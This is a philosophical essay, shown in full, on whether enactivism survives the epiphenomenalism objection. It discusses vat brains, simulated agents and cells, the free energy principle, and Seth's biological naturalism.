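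Cosmelli and Thompson's best response is that Block has no clear test either for which parts of a system constitute a process and which only cause it. They point out that the two are hard to tell apart when everything in the system affects everything else. This seems fair, and it means that Block can't just assume the line between them falls at the skull, but it doesn't show that the line falls anywhere else.

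In *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution*, Gallagher (2018) proposes that enactivists should use a broader notion of constitution, which applies to processes over time and includes two-way causal relations. In the thermostat example, the room cools the metal strip, and the strip turns on the heater that warms the room, so the room is part of temperature regulation on this notion. But the room is still not part of the strip's bending. An enactivist who adopts this notion still has to show that experience is more like the regulation than the bending.

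### Dreams and brain stimulation

A dream seems to be a natural case of experience without the usual interaction. The woman can dream of a tomato while lying still with her eyes shut. In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*, O'Regan and Block (2012) disagree about what dreams imply for the sensorimotor theory. Block says that when he turns his head in a dream, he is as likely to find a new object as another side of the same one. He challenges O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that holds whether someone sees, imagines or dreams of red, but not when the colour is green.

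O'Regan answers that the dreamer's brain is in the same state as when it is "tuned" to the laws of red, so it registers them as applying even though they don't. Block objects that on this account the brain explains the experience, and that "tuned" is only a metaphor. O'Regan replies that the brain state matters only because of the laws it is tuned to.

Block seems to have the stronger argument, at least about what experience needs at the time it occurs. O'Regan ends up saying that his theory directly involves neither actual activity nor a disposition to act. If so, he has little reason to deny that the woman's brain could see red in the vat, since it learned the laws of red during her years outside it.

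The brain that forms by chance is harder for O'Regan, because he says that the relevant laws must have been learned previously. Suppose this brain exactly matches the woman's. If it lacks experience because it never learned anything, then two brains that would send all the same commands differ in consciousness only because of their pasts, and the epiphenomenalism objection returns. If instead being tuned depends only on how the brain is organized now, the chance brain is tuned too, which is the result Block wanted.

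Dreams are much less of a problem for autopoietic enactivists, because the dreamer is still breathing and her body is still regulating her blood sugar. In Venieri's version of the vat, which she takes from the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people's bodies alive and motionless while a computer gives them a simulated body and world. If these people have experiences, perceiving doesn't require real movement, but it may still require a living body.

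Similarly, a small electrical current applied to the visual cortex can make a patient see spots of light that didn't come through her eyes. O'Regan accepts that stimulation could produce an experience like normal seeing, at least until the person moved and the usual sensory changes didn't follow. This is good evidence for Block's view of particular experiences.

But the patient was already conscious before the current was switched on. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* distinguishes being in a particular conscious state, such as seeing red, from being conscious at all, and argues that only the second requires a body. Venieri asks why being conscious at all should depend on the body more intimately than seeing red does. The paper's answer is again that the brain systems involved are tightly coupled to the body, but tight coupling doesn't show that the body is more than a cause of consciousness.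 Neither dreams nor brain stimulation can settle whether it is, because the living body is present in both cases.

### How far the reply reaches

Cosmelli and Thompson make a good case that a brain without anything like a body could not be a functional duplicate of a living person. This reply to the objection's first premise works if the vat only stores the brain and feeds it signals.

It doesn't work nearly as well against the simulated woman, who has a simulated heart and glands, and a simulated kitchen to walk around in. Her simulated brain controls and responds to all of these. If a body is whatever has the right functional organization, she seems to have one.

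They could insist that the substitute must be physical. They do say that the sense organs and limbs must be real, not virtual, and that matter and energy must flow through the system. But they want real organs mostly because a computer couldn't keep up with the brain. That practical limit disappears if we suppose, as the objection does, that the simulation succeeds. Similarly, a living brain in a vat needs real glucose because simulated glucose won't keep a neuron alive, but a simulated brain needs only simulated glucose. To rule out the simulated woman, an enactivist would need a separate argument that consciousness requires real metabolism.

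The reply gives the body a large role, but only because of what the body does, so anything else that did the same things would matter just as much. If consciousness depends only on functional organization, then every functional duplicate of a conscious being is also conscious, and there is no unconscious duplicate to suggest that consciousness has no effect. An enactivist who accepts this reply has to accept that a conscious being might have a body of metal and plastic, and perhaps even a simulated one.

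## The virtual body and whether the simulated agent is conscious too

In the vat case, the surrogate body mattered only for what it did for the brain, and a simulated body can do the same for a simulated brain. One natural conclusion is that the simulated woman is conscious too. This contradicts the objection's second premise, that the duplicate has no experience.

To see what the simulation would have to preserve, suppose the real tomato is a ball with a radius of 4 centimetres and the real woman's eye is 50 centimetres from its centre. The tomato then takes up 2 arcsin(4/50), or about 9 degrees, of her visual field. If she leans in to 25 centimetres, the angle grows to about 18 degrees. If she instead steps 30 centimetres to the left, her line of sight to the tomato turns by about 31 degrees, revealing a strip roughly that wide on the tomato's left side and hiding a similar strip on the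 right.

The program stores the simulated tomato's radius and the positions of the tomato and the eye, and uses the same formulas to calculate the same angles. When the simulated brain sends the command to lean in, the program halves the distance, and the image on the simulated retina becomes about twice as wide. If someone in the simulation puts left-right reversing goggles on the simulated woman, the program flips the image and she reaches the wrong way until she adapts. The simulation has every loop between movement and sensation that the real woman has, including the ones she never uses.

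According to wide functionalism, an agent's functional profile determines her mental states, and that profile includes her body and surroundings. A simulated brain that received only recorded signals would not have the same profile as the real woman, because leaning in would not change those signals. The simulated woman in her simulated kitchen does have the same profile, so if it is what makes the real woman conscious, the simulated woman is conscious too.

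This also answers the version of the objection that survived earlier, on which consciousness makes no difference to what an agent does once we hold her profile fixed. For a wide functionalist, anyone with the same profile must have the same consciousness, just as a figure with four equal sides and four right angles must be a square, so the agent can't have an unconscious duplicate to compare her with.

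The wide boundary requires a functionalist to describe the objects around an agent, as well as her mind, by what they do. One woman's profile includes a tomato full of water and sugar, while the other's includes some stored numbers. The two profiles match only if we describe the tomato by what it does in the loop, such as how its appearance changes when she moves.

### What the body is for

In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) proposes an account of the body that suits this reply. He argues that people who emphasize the body in cognitive science have relied on two ideas that can conflict. According to one, the details of the human body make a special contribution to the mind, so a creature with a very different body couldn't have a mind quite like ours. Noë, for example, claims that only a creature with a body like ours could perceive as we do. According to the other, which Clark calls extended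 functionalism, the body is an instrument that connects the brain and its surroundings into a larger system, and what matters to the mind is how that system processes information.

An experiment by Ballard and colleagues shows how a bodily movement can be part of such a system. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen by moving spare blocks with a mouse, while the researchers tracked their eyes. The participants looked back at the pattern surprisingly often, for example both before and after picking up a block. When the researchers changed a block's colour while a participant was looking elsewhere, the participant usually didn't notice. Ballard and colleagues concluded that people took in only one fact at a glance, either a colour or a position, and looked again when they needed the other. They were using the screen as a memory and retrieving information from it by moving their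 eyes.

If that is what the eye movement contributes, something else could contribute it instead. Clark imagines an accountant called Ada, who copies numbers onto a scratchpad and looks back at them when she needs them. A snake-like creature called Adder follows the same procedure on a touch screen, wriggling to make marks that it can then feel. A third agent, Odder, does in its head some of the steps that Ada and Adder do outside theirs. Clark thinks an extended functionalist can credit all three with the same mental states, at least the ones relevant to accounting. Ada's hands and eyes are part of how she does the accounts, but it doesn't follow that anyone who thinks as she does must have hands and eyes.

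Accounting is a convenient example for him, because hardly anyone thinks that what matters about adding up a column is how it feels. Clark considers a compromise on which the details of the body matter to experience but not to reasoning. He doubts that this is true in general, since later processing in the brain could make up for differences at the sense organs. Flicker, another of his creatures, has a single eye that moves rapidly from side to side across its face. With some changes to its brain, Flicker might work out depth by the same procedure we use with two eyes. Noë, by contrast, thinks every difference in how sensation depends on movement makes at least a slight difference to experience. Clark and Josefa Toribio have called this view "sensorimotor chauvinism".

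He does accept that readiness to act is part of some experiences, mainly those of orientation, location and presence. Suppose certain creatures reach, climb and plan as smoothly as we do, and their own success never surprises them. It is hard to make sense of the claim that they see the world upside down. If that is right, seeing something as above you partly consists in being ready to reach up for it. But this gives no reason to think that the creatures need human arms to see things that way, and the simulated woman is ready to reach up for things in her own kitchen.

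At the end of the paper, Clark tentatively suggests that, for the purposes of cognitive science, the body just is whatever plays certain roles. It is where an agent's decisions first affect the world and where her sensing and acting come together. It also lets her use her surroundings to simplify her thinking, as Ada does with the scratchpad. A body in this sense need not be flesh, or even a single continuous object, and Clark explicitly allows virtual bodies. He adds that whatever keeps an agent alive could be separate from whatever she senses and acts with. By this standard the simulated woman has a body, and it would be misleading to call her a disembodied program.

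Clark doesn't offer this as a theory of consciousness, though, and he thinks human consciousness is in the head. Anyone who uses his account of the body to show that the simulated woman is conscious goes further than he does.

### Whether flesh adds anything of its own

Dempsey and Shani, who had earlier argued that consciousness has effects, replied to Clark in *Stressing the Flesh* (2013). They hold that the body contributes to what experience is like, and that the brain and surroundings couldn't make up for its absence in the way, or on the scale, that Clark imagines.

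Fear is a good case for those who think a flesh-and-blood body matters to feeling. A frightened person's heart pounds and her stomach tightens, and it is hard to say how much of the fear would be left without these changes. If Odder's brain did internally whatever a pounding heart does for other creatures, Odder might run away just as promptly, but defenders of this view can say that Odder still wouldn't feel fear as we do.

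Clark wrote his paper first, but it suggests how he would probably answer. In a note, he discusses Damasio's theory that bodily responses summarize past experience and so help people choose. An uneasy feeling in the stomach, for example, might steer someone away from a bad investment. Clark says that this requires some body in the loop, but apparently not a specific type of body. He could say the same about the pounding heart. The agent needs something that changes quickly under threat and shifts the agent's attention and choices, and the simulated woman's simulated heart does that.

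Who is right depends on how strong the claim about flesh is. Perhaps only a real heart could in practice send the brain such detailed and well-timed signals. A wide functionalist can accept this, since she only has to specify the profile in fine detail. The stronger claim is that two agents could match in every detail relevant to what they do and still feel different because only one of them has flesh. That claim brings back the epiphenomenalism objection, because both agents would scream at the same moment and describe their fear in the same words.

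### Which enactivists can accept a conscious simulation

Sensorimotor enactivists can most easily accept that the simulated agent is conscious, because they already allow for conscious machines. Degenaar and O'Regan compare a battery-powered machine that acts and talks like a person with a living system that has a metabolism but can only guide a missile. The living system gets nutrients only when it guides the missile well. They say a sensorimotor enactivist would attribute conscious perception to the machine but not to the living system, while an autopoietic enactivist would have to do the reverse.

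An autopoietic enactivist doesn't have to say that the living missile guider is conscious, because she thinks that self-production is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient.

To explain why an ordinary missile isn't conscious, Degenaar and O'Regan compare consciousness with intelligence. A machine that can do only one thing isn't intelligent, however well it does it. But we don't conclude that intelligence requires a special ingredient beyond a broad range of abilities and the flexibility to use them. Similarly, the missile may need only more perceptual skills, and more ways to use them in planning and speech, to be conscious. An autopoietic enactivist can reply that intelligence is a matter of performance but consciousness may not be, and the comparison gives her no reason to change her mind. Degenaar and O'Regan admit they haven't shown that their view is correct.

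Degenaar and O'Regan use the term "living dead" for beings that have all our perceptual abilities and behave as we do but lack the self-producing organization of life. To avoid admitting unconscious beings of this kind, an autopoietic enactivist has to deny that they are possible, and so deny the objection's first premise. Degenaar and O'Regan treat whether such beings are possible as an empirical question. On their view, if the living dead existed, they would be conscious machines.

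The machine in this example is a robot in a real room, so Degenaar and O'Regan's argument about it doesn't automatically apply to the simulated woman. The argument relies on abilities that people can observe. We could watch the robot pick up a tomato from our own table, but we could follow the simulated woman only on a display. Still, she explores her kitchen as flexibly as anyone explores theirs, and she could discuss her tomato with us if the programmer gave her a text link. It would be strange for a sensorimotor enactivist to accept the robot and reject her, unless the enactivist can explain why perceptual skills have to involve objects that we could touch.

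Autopoietic enactivists seem to have a better reason to deny that the simulated agent is conscious. However, in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, Gonçalves (2025) argues that their view is a form of functionalism. He starts by noting that the original idea of autopoiesis fits a single cell better than a person. A person's skin is the obvious counterpart to the cell's membrane, but it doesn't select and take in the matter and energy she needs. Autopoietic enactivists can solve this by using the more general idea of autonomy, which doesn't require a membrane. Gonçalves points out that this defines a living system by its organization, as a functionalist would.

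He thinks different materials could realize the self-maintaining organization as a whole, whereas traditional functionalists said this about individual states such as pain. He allows that a silicon system with the right organization would be both alive and capable of cognition. Autopoietic enactivists are commonly thought to be unable to be functionalists, partly because they care about living things and functionalists don't care about materials. His view removes this reason, since an enactivist may care about living things because of how they are organized.

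Gonçalves also counts a person together with the notebook she thinks with as an autonomous system, which seems too broad. Reading and writing may keep a train of thought going, but they don't make more paper or repair the notebook when it gets wet. By Gonçalves's standard, a commuter and her car might also qualify, since the car takes her to the job that pays for its petrol. If autonomy requires so little, it no longer identifies what is special about living things.

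But Gonçalves wants to keep the connection with biology. He says that autonomy never fully detaches from its material foundation in living cells, or in some hypothetical structure that is functionally equivalent to a cell. If a computed cell counts as equivalent, then an autopoietic enactivist who follows him should say that the simulated woman is alive as well as conscious. If the equivalent structure has to take in real matter and energy, she is neither. So his argument allows for silicon organisms but doesn't settle whether simulated ones are possible.

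### What a simulation keeps

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, classify theories of consciousness by how detailed a description of a system must be to capture what its consciousness depends on. They illustrate this with a simulated hurricane and a simulated calculator. The simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, because the program reproduces the mathematics of a hurricane but contains no water. The simulated calculator does add, because adding depends only on steps that the program carries out. We would have to know which of the two a simulated mind resembles to know whether it is a real mind, and the examples don't settle this.

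They distinguish five levels of description. The last column below applies these levels to the simulated woman, who isn't one of their examples.

| Level | What it describes | Does the simulated woman have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Yes, if simulated movements count |
| 2. Computational | The steps by which the system processes information | Yes |
| 3. Intrinsic causal structure | How the system's physical parts constrain one another | Probably not, on an ordinary computer |
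| 4. Organismic | Self-maintenance and the regulation of the body's internal state | Only as computed states |
| 5. Organism-environment | The coupling between an agent and her surroundings | Only as computed states |

Chandaria and colleagues put enactivism at the fifth level. They treat the last three levels as aspects of how a system is physically implemented, and say that if consciousness depends on the implementation, a simulation discards what matters. This suggests that an enactivist should deny that the simulated woman is conscious. The possible bodies they list for AI systems on this view, which include robots, vehicles and drones, are also all physical.

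However, the step from the second level to the fifth both makes the description finer and widens the boundary. Clark widens the boundary to include Ada's scratchpad but keeps the grain of description coarse. For him, looking back at a number is just a step in a procedure, and it doesn't matter what the pad is made of. A simulation can preserve that kind of organization as easily as it preserves addition. So even if consciousness depends on the coupling between an agent and her surroundings, we can't tell whether the simulated woman is conscious until we know the grain at which the coupling matters.

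Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each theory a single critical level is an idealization, and that a theory may have requirements at several levels. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which levels they assumed to matter as on how they read the evidence. They don't present that range as an empirical finding.

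They set epiphenomenalism aside, without claiming that it is false, because their method needs evidence, and experiences with no effects would leave none. Wide functionalism avoids this problem. If the profile that leads the woman to say the tomato looks red also determines how it looks to her, then her report is good evidence of her experience, and the simulated woman's report is good evidence of hers.

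### What the reply commits its holder to

Anyone who gives this reply must accept that consciousness doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, as long as the material can support the right profile. Chandaria and colleagues warn against inferring too quickly that any material could do this because several could. Some materials may be unable to support a fast or complicated enough system. But a wide functionalist who accepts computed states as a body and a kitchen has no reason to exclude a material merely because it isn't biological.

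The wide functionalist also has to accept some strange conscious beings. Suppose the computer takes a day to calculate each second of the simulated woman's life. A two-second glance at the tomato then takes two days, and the operators can pause it overnight. The clock in the woman's kitchen slows down with her, so her profile is the same and she notices nothing. The wide functionalist has to say that the tomato still looks red to the woman. She can reply that a slow calculator still adds, but that will persuade only people who already think that seeing is like adding in the relevant way. If she finds it unbelievable that such a slow simulation is conscious, she can include its speed relative to the outside world in the profile, but then she has to explain why that speed matters to the woman's experience.

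The wide functionalist also needs functional roles to have effects. For her, an experience is a matter of filling a role, so if the realizer does all the causing and the role does none, she hasn't saved consciousness from epiphenomenalism.

The reply also doesn't explain why a profile should come with any experience. Some enactivists hope that including the active body will help close this "explanatory gap" between a physical process and what it is like to undergo it. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that enactivism doesn't close the gap on a narrow reading of what realizes experience, and that on a wide reading both enactivism and its rivals close it.

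Suppose a purely physical process involving light, nerve signals and moving eyes realizes the woman's experience. Someone could know all about this process and still ask why it feels like anything, and learning about her arms and the table would only give him more physical facts. If the realizer also includes what the process is like for her, there is no longer a gap, but a philosopher who thinks that experience happens entirely in the brain can include the same thing in his description of the brain.

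Thompson's approach seems open to this problem. He recasts the gap as the question of how the body we experience relates to the living body that biologists study. Degenaar and O'Regan object that his account of perception already includes bodily experience, whereas they want to understand the experience of a colour. Thompson could reply that he never meant to derive experience from something that lacks it. That may be sensible, but it doesn't give him an advantage over a rival who also starts from experience.

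A wide functionalist can accept the dilemma. Her aim was to show that consciousness has effects, which doesn't require explaining why it exists. But she can't claim that her wide boundary explains why it exists.

### Whether what remains is still enactivism

The best case for counting wide functionalism as enactivism starts from the simulated brain that receives only recorded signals. A wide functionalist can deny that this brain sees a tomato, even if it goes through the same states as the simulated woman's brain, because nothing it does affects what it receives. Block would say that the brain states are what matter. So the wide functionalist still disagrees with him about whether engagement is part of experience, which is the main thing enactivists and their opponents have argued about. Enactivism was always a view about what agents do, and sensorimotor enactivists in particular never said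 that this required proteins.

The best argument against this uses Odder. Clark allows an extended functionalist to say that it doesn't matter whether a step happens inside or outside the head. Suppose, then, that surgeons move all the calculations for the simulated kitchen into an unused part of a living woman's brain. She lies still with her eyes shut. When the rest of her brain sends the command to step left, that part works out how the tomato would look from there and sends back the appropriate signals. Only the location of the loops has changed. If location doesn't matter, she has the same experience as the woman in the kitchen, and it all happens inside her skull, which is very close to what Block originally believed.

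An enactivist could reply that the spare part of the brain is now the woman's environment, because it resists her and can surprise her as a kitchen does. This reply is consistent and even explains why the arrangement would feel like being in a kitchen. But it defines "environment" by its role, just as Clark did with "body", and an enactivist who accepts that definition can no longer object to the claim that experience happens entirely in the brain, only to theories that leave out the loops.

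That may be enough for a sensorimotor enactivist, since her theory is about the loops. Degenaar and O'Regan would still resist Clark's description of the loops as information processing. This disagreement is about how to explain perception, and it gives them little reason to disagree with him about which agents are conscious. An autopoietic enactivist has to give up much more, unless a program that computes a cell's self-production also produces itself.

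## The simulated cell and whether simulating a process is carrying it out

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a program of this kind in 1974. It simulates a cell that makes and repairs its own membrane, and they used it to show that a few simple reactions are enough for autopoiesis. Autopoietic enactivists have to be careful about saying that the simulated cell really produces itself, because if it does, a simulated woman could be alive, and they lose their main reason for denying that she is conscious.

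### A membrane on a grid

The model is a flat grid of squares, each of which is empty or holds one particle. Substrate particles are the raw material, links are the building blocks of the membrane, and a catalyst turns substrate into links without changing itself. The free particles wander at random from square to square while the program applies three rules:

1. *Production.* Two substrate particles near a catalyst can turn into one link.
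2. *Bonding.* Neighbouring links can bond, each with at most two others, so they form chains.
3. *Decay.* Any link can break down into two substrate particles.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but catalysts and free links can't.

A run starts with one catalyst surrounded by substrate. The catalyst turns substrate into links, which build up around it and sometimes join into a closed ring, the membrane. Substrate can still drift in, and the catalyst turns it into new links, which can't get out. When a link in the membrane decays, one of these spare links may drift into the gap and bond with both ends. The membrane keeps the catalyst and the spare links together, and the catalyst makes the links that repair the membrane.

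Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in the 1990s and found that the cell depended on a rule the 1974 paper had left out. As they reported in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), they found the rule only by studying the unpublished code of an early version. It stops free links from bonding with each other when they are close to a chain. Without it, the free links inside the cell clump together and can't move into the gaps. Keisuke Suzuki and Takashi Ikegami later extended the model so that the whole cell could move.

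A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the missing rule matters. Suppose the ring has 12 links, and each has a 0.001 chance of decaying at each step, so a gap opens about every 83 steps. While the gap is open, each step brings a 0.2 chance that a spare link fills it and a 0.01 chance that the catalyst escapes. The gap is then repaired before the catalyst escapes in about 95 percent of cases (0.2/0.21). On average the 21st gap is fatal, and the cell lasts roughly 1,850 steps. If clumping reduces the chance of repair to 0.01 per step, half of all gaps are fatal, and the cell lasts fewer than 300 steps on average.

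So the simulated cell can die, and what goes on inside it affects how soon. A droplet of real chemicals with the same chances of decay, repair and escape would last as many steps.

### What would be producing itself

The computer doesn't produce itself. It was built in a factory, and running the program doesn't make any transistors. When the simulated ring breaks and the catalyst drifts away, the computer works as well as before but stores a different arrangement of particles.

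A better candidate is the pattern of stored particles. The pattern lasts because its earlier states lead to later ones, and if someone deletes the catalyst, the ring soon disappears. But unlike a real membrane molecule, which consists of the atoms that went into it, a stored link doesn't consist of the two stored substrate particles that came before it. The processor has only written new values in memory locations that existed before the link appeared and will still exist after it decays.

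Whether the stored pattern counts as self-producing depends on the definition of autopoiesis. It arguably does if an autopoietic system is any network of processes that keeps regenerating the parts that carry them out. If the system must also build those parts from matter it takes in, the pattern only represents self-production. Gonçalves left this open when he allowed for structures functionally equivalent to a living cell.

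Margaret Boden made a similar distinction about metabolism in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). In the weakest sense, metabolizing just means depending on energy, as any running program does. In a stronger sense, a creature has a body and uses its own store of energy, as a robot might. In the strongest sense, it also uses that energy to build and maintain its body, which excludes the robot. An autopoietic enactivist who wants to exclude the simulated woman needs at least the second sense, and probably the third.

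### Having something to lose

Enactivists have a reason to prefer the stricter definition. They are interested in living things partly because of what they call precariousness, which means that a living body falls apart unless it keeps working to prevent this. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) explain in *Strange (mental) machines* that, on this view, the constant threat of disintegration gives an organism a need to act, and so gives its surroundings meaning.

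The 1974 program seems to lack this. A memory location that stores "link" takes no more work to maintain than one that stores "substrate", so when the simulated membrane decays, nothing physical falls apart. An enactivist can therefore answer the epiphenomenalism objection by saying that a simulated agent maintains nothing and risks nothing, however closely its movements match those of a living one.

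She might add that organisms can notice when they are nearing the limits of what they can survive and change course in time, an ability enactivists call "adaptivity". Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues doubt that this helps. If a simple organism evaluates its condition through changes in its structure that reliably produce the right response, it works by a mechanism, which we could describe as a computation. If something else inside the organism has to judge what those changes mean, we need to explain how that judge works, and so on without end.

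The argument suggests that enactivists shouldn't look for what a simulation lacks in how an organism evaluates its condition, because a simulation can copy that. They have to rely instead on the fact that a living thing really can fall apart. The argument doesn't show that organisms are computers, since we can also describe the weather as a computation.

### Wiese's argument from the free energy principle

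Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, gives a more exact account of what a simulation might lack. He starts from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to describe things that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Such things spend most of their time in a small range of states. A human body, for example, is nearly always at about 37 °C. In the free energy principle, the measure of how unusual a state is is called "surprisal". It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding that kind of thing in that state.

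Suppose a woman is in bed on a cold night, and for a creature like her the probability of having warm skin is 0.9 and of having cold skin is 0.1. The surprisal of cold skin is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, while that of warm skin is only about 0.1. To stay alive, she has to keep surprisal low over time. She can't measure it directly, but she can reduce another quantity that is never smaller than it:

free energy = surprisal + error

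The error term measures how far her beliefs about the causes of her sensations are from the best ones available. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution that her internal states encode, so even a bacterium can have one.

When her blanket slips off, she at first thinks the draught is coming from the window. If this mistake adds 0.5, her free energy is 2.8. Realizing that the blanket has slipped reduces it to 2.3, but further thought won't reduce it any more. She has to pull the blanket back up to get it down to 0.1.

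A computer can go through the same calculation. It stores "cold skin", works out the values 2.8 and 2.3, issues a command to pull up a simulated blanket, and ends with 0.1. The computer has processed the same temperature information as the woman, but it hasn't regulated its own temperature, and its chips may have been at 60 °C the whole time.

Wiese assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in a living organism, and asks what else an artificial system might need. He finds four features that conscious organisms have and ordinary computers lack:

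- An organism's particular body strongly constrains what it computes.
- It computes cheaply, because much of the energy this takes is energy it needs to stay alive anyway.
- It continues to exist partly because of what it computes.
- Cause and effect flow between its physical states in the same way as between the states that the computation describes.

Wiese doesn't think consciousness requires the first two. Very different animals seem to be conscious, so the constraints can't be very specific, and a machine that uses energy inefficiently might still be conscious. The third is close to the enactivist's idea of having something to lose. The woman's calculation about her blanket helps to keep her alive, while the computer will continue to exist whatever it calculates. But Wiese thinks this condition may be too strong, and doesn't try to defend it.

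He has more confidence in the fourth. The cold acts on the nerves in the woman's skin, which act on her brain through other nerves. In a conventional computer, one memory location stores the temperature of her skin and another stores the state of her brain, and neither acts on the other directly. The processor fetches both numbers, applies a rule and writes the results back. Kanai and Ma demand that anyone who claims the simulation is missing a structure say which one, and Wiese at least does that.

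The woman's nerve signals also pass through intermediaries, such as her spinal cord, but her spinal cord is part of the body that the simulation describes, while the processor isn't part of the simulated woman.

Wiese also gives a reason to think the difference matters. Surgeons could in principle take a brain out of a vat and put it back into a body without changing the brain's internal structure. No one could do this with the simulated woman's brain, because no separate piece of the computer corresponds to it. An engineer could copy her program into a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind. Wiese admits that he has no decisive answer to opponents who say that copying the program is good enough.

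Wiese's condition wouldn't satisfy an autopoietic enactivist either, because a different kind of computer, with no separation between memory and processor, might meet it without being alive or having anything to lose. His argument also doesn't refute epiphenomenalism. He assumes that consciousness helps organisms survive, and acknowledges that he can't rule out that it has no effects.

### Seth and the storm that wets nothing

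In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

He points out that simulating something is not generally the same as bringing it about. A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, and simulated digestion breaks down no food. We can be sure that simulating a thing produces it only if computation is enough for that thing, so anyone who expects a simulated brain to be conscious is already assuming that computation is enough for consciousness.

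Computation is enough to carry out some processes, such as arithmetic on a simulated calculator. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* gives another example, a simulated Atari console on which one can really play the game *Adventure*. Seth accepts that some simulations carry out what they simulate, so the example of the simulated storm shows only that not all of them do.

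Some philosophers reply that the storm is wet for people inside the simulation. Seth answers that this also assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody inside can feel wet unless computation is enough for experience. He is right, but someone who uses the storm to show that a simulated woman feels nothing assumes the opposite, that experience is more like rain than like arithmetic.

So Seth needs a separate reason to connect experience with life. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its guesses. Many of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure and temperature within safe limits. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while seeing a tomato mostly feels like finding out what is there.

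Seth also argues that this regulation extends down to single neurons, which have to keep themselves alive too. He cites a study suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A simulation could reproduce the timing of those signals without containing any such chemicals. In a computer we can separate the program from the hardware, but Seth thinks that in a brain there may be no level at which the material stops mattering.

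This is good evidence that neurons are hard to copy exactly, but much weaker evidence that clearing away chemicals has anything to do with experience. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth's general view but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on predictive processing.

The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes at length a more damaging reply from the philosopher Matthias Michel. Michel says there is no evidence that the processes Seth describes are specific to consciousness. Sponges and yeast also minimize free energy, if the theory is right. People under general anaesthesia keep digesting and fighting infections, and this helps keep them alive though they feel nothing.

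Seth can answer that he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient, just as oxygen is necessary for fire but not sufficient. But we know that fires need oxygen because we have watched them go out without it. To test Seth's claim in the same way, we would have to compare a living agent with an otherwise similar lifeless one and find out which of them was conscious. If the two have the same functional profile, they will give the same answers to every question we ask them, so their answers can't tell us. The epiphenomenalism objection is therefore a problem for the evidence for biological naturalism, as well as for its account of what consciousness does.

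Seth's point about emotions doesn't avoid this difficulty. If fear feels bad because of how it helps regulate the body, a simulated agent whose fear regulates a simulated body has the same feature. He would have to show that the explanation depends on the body being real.

### The sleeper and her copy

One recent thought experiment tries to show what even a perfect simulation loses. The woman in bed from the earlier example pulls up a blanket when she is cold and opens a window when she is hot. Without her noticing, a superintelligent alien scans every molecule of her and her surroundings and runs a simulation of them on its computer. The computer will break down if it gets too hot. The simulated woman doesn't know this and keeps adjusting her simulated blanket.

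| What happens | The sleeper | Her copy | The alien's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blanket slips | She cools and pulls it back | Her simulated temperature falls, and she pulls back a simulated blanket | Its temperature doesn't change |
| The room freezes and she can't get warm | She dies | She dies in the simulation | It keeps running |
| The computer's fan fails | Nothing | She notices nothing until she stops | It overheats |

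The first row shows that what the copy does with her blanket affects no physical temperature, so she regulates only a simulated one. Defenders of the argument conclude that her thoughts about warmth are no longer about what keeps her going. On their view, when she worries about getting too hot, she is worrying about a number in the simulation, while the real danger is that the computer's fan fails.

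The natural answer is that simulated temperature affects the copy as real temperature affects the sleeper. It makes the copy shiver and reach for the blanket, and it kills her if it falls too far. The second row supports this, because after the copy dies, the computer keeps calculating the states of a simulated corpse, but nobody in the simulation reaches for a blanket. A simulated agent therefore risks her own continued activity, which is a good part of what the sleeper could lose too.

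In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Schilling and Krauss (2026) agree. They think consciousness depends on closed loops between a cognitive system, a body and an environment, and that a virtual body could provide the necessary regulation. On their view, the copy's blanket would work as well as the sleeper's.

The copy's ignorance of the fan doesn't prove much either. The sleeper may not know that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, which could also kill her, but she is still regulating her temperature. Those who see a difference between the two can reply that the sleeper maintains at least some of the matter she is made of, while nothing the copy does helps maintain the chips that run the simulation.

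We could tell the copy about the fan and let her control it, and a sensible copy would then take great care of it. But the sleeper has no such fan, so the two would start to behave differently, and the copy would no longer be a functional duplicate. To keep her a perfect duplicate, we have to leave her ignorant of what she runs on. Her lack of concern for her hardware is therefore partly a result of how we set up the comparison, and it doesn't show that simulated agents in general can't look after themselves.

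### What the living body changes

If staying alive is something an agent does, the objection's third premise is false of the sleeper and her copy, because the profile they share doesn't explain everything each of them does. The sleeper's body is alive and at 37 °C in the morning partly because she pulled up the blanket, whereas nothing the copy did kept a living body warm. Replacing the living body with a computed one changes this outcome, so by the difference-making test the body isn't idle.

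An enactivist can also say that the two perform different actions. Pulling up a blanket requires a blanket, and the copy doesn't have one. On this view, what someone does depends partly on her surroundings, even if her muscles would receive the same commands anywhere.

A similar view about thought and language is called content externalism. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, even if what is in their heads is relevantly like what is in ours. The copy's "I'm cold" might likewise come to be about simulated temperature, so that she and the sleeper use the same words to report different things.

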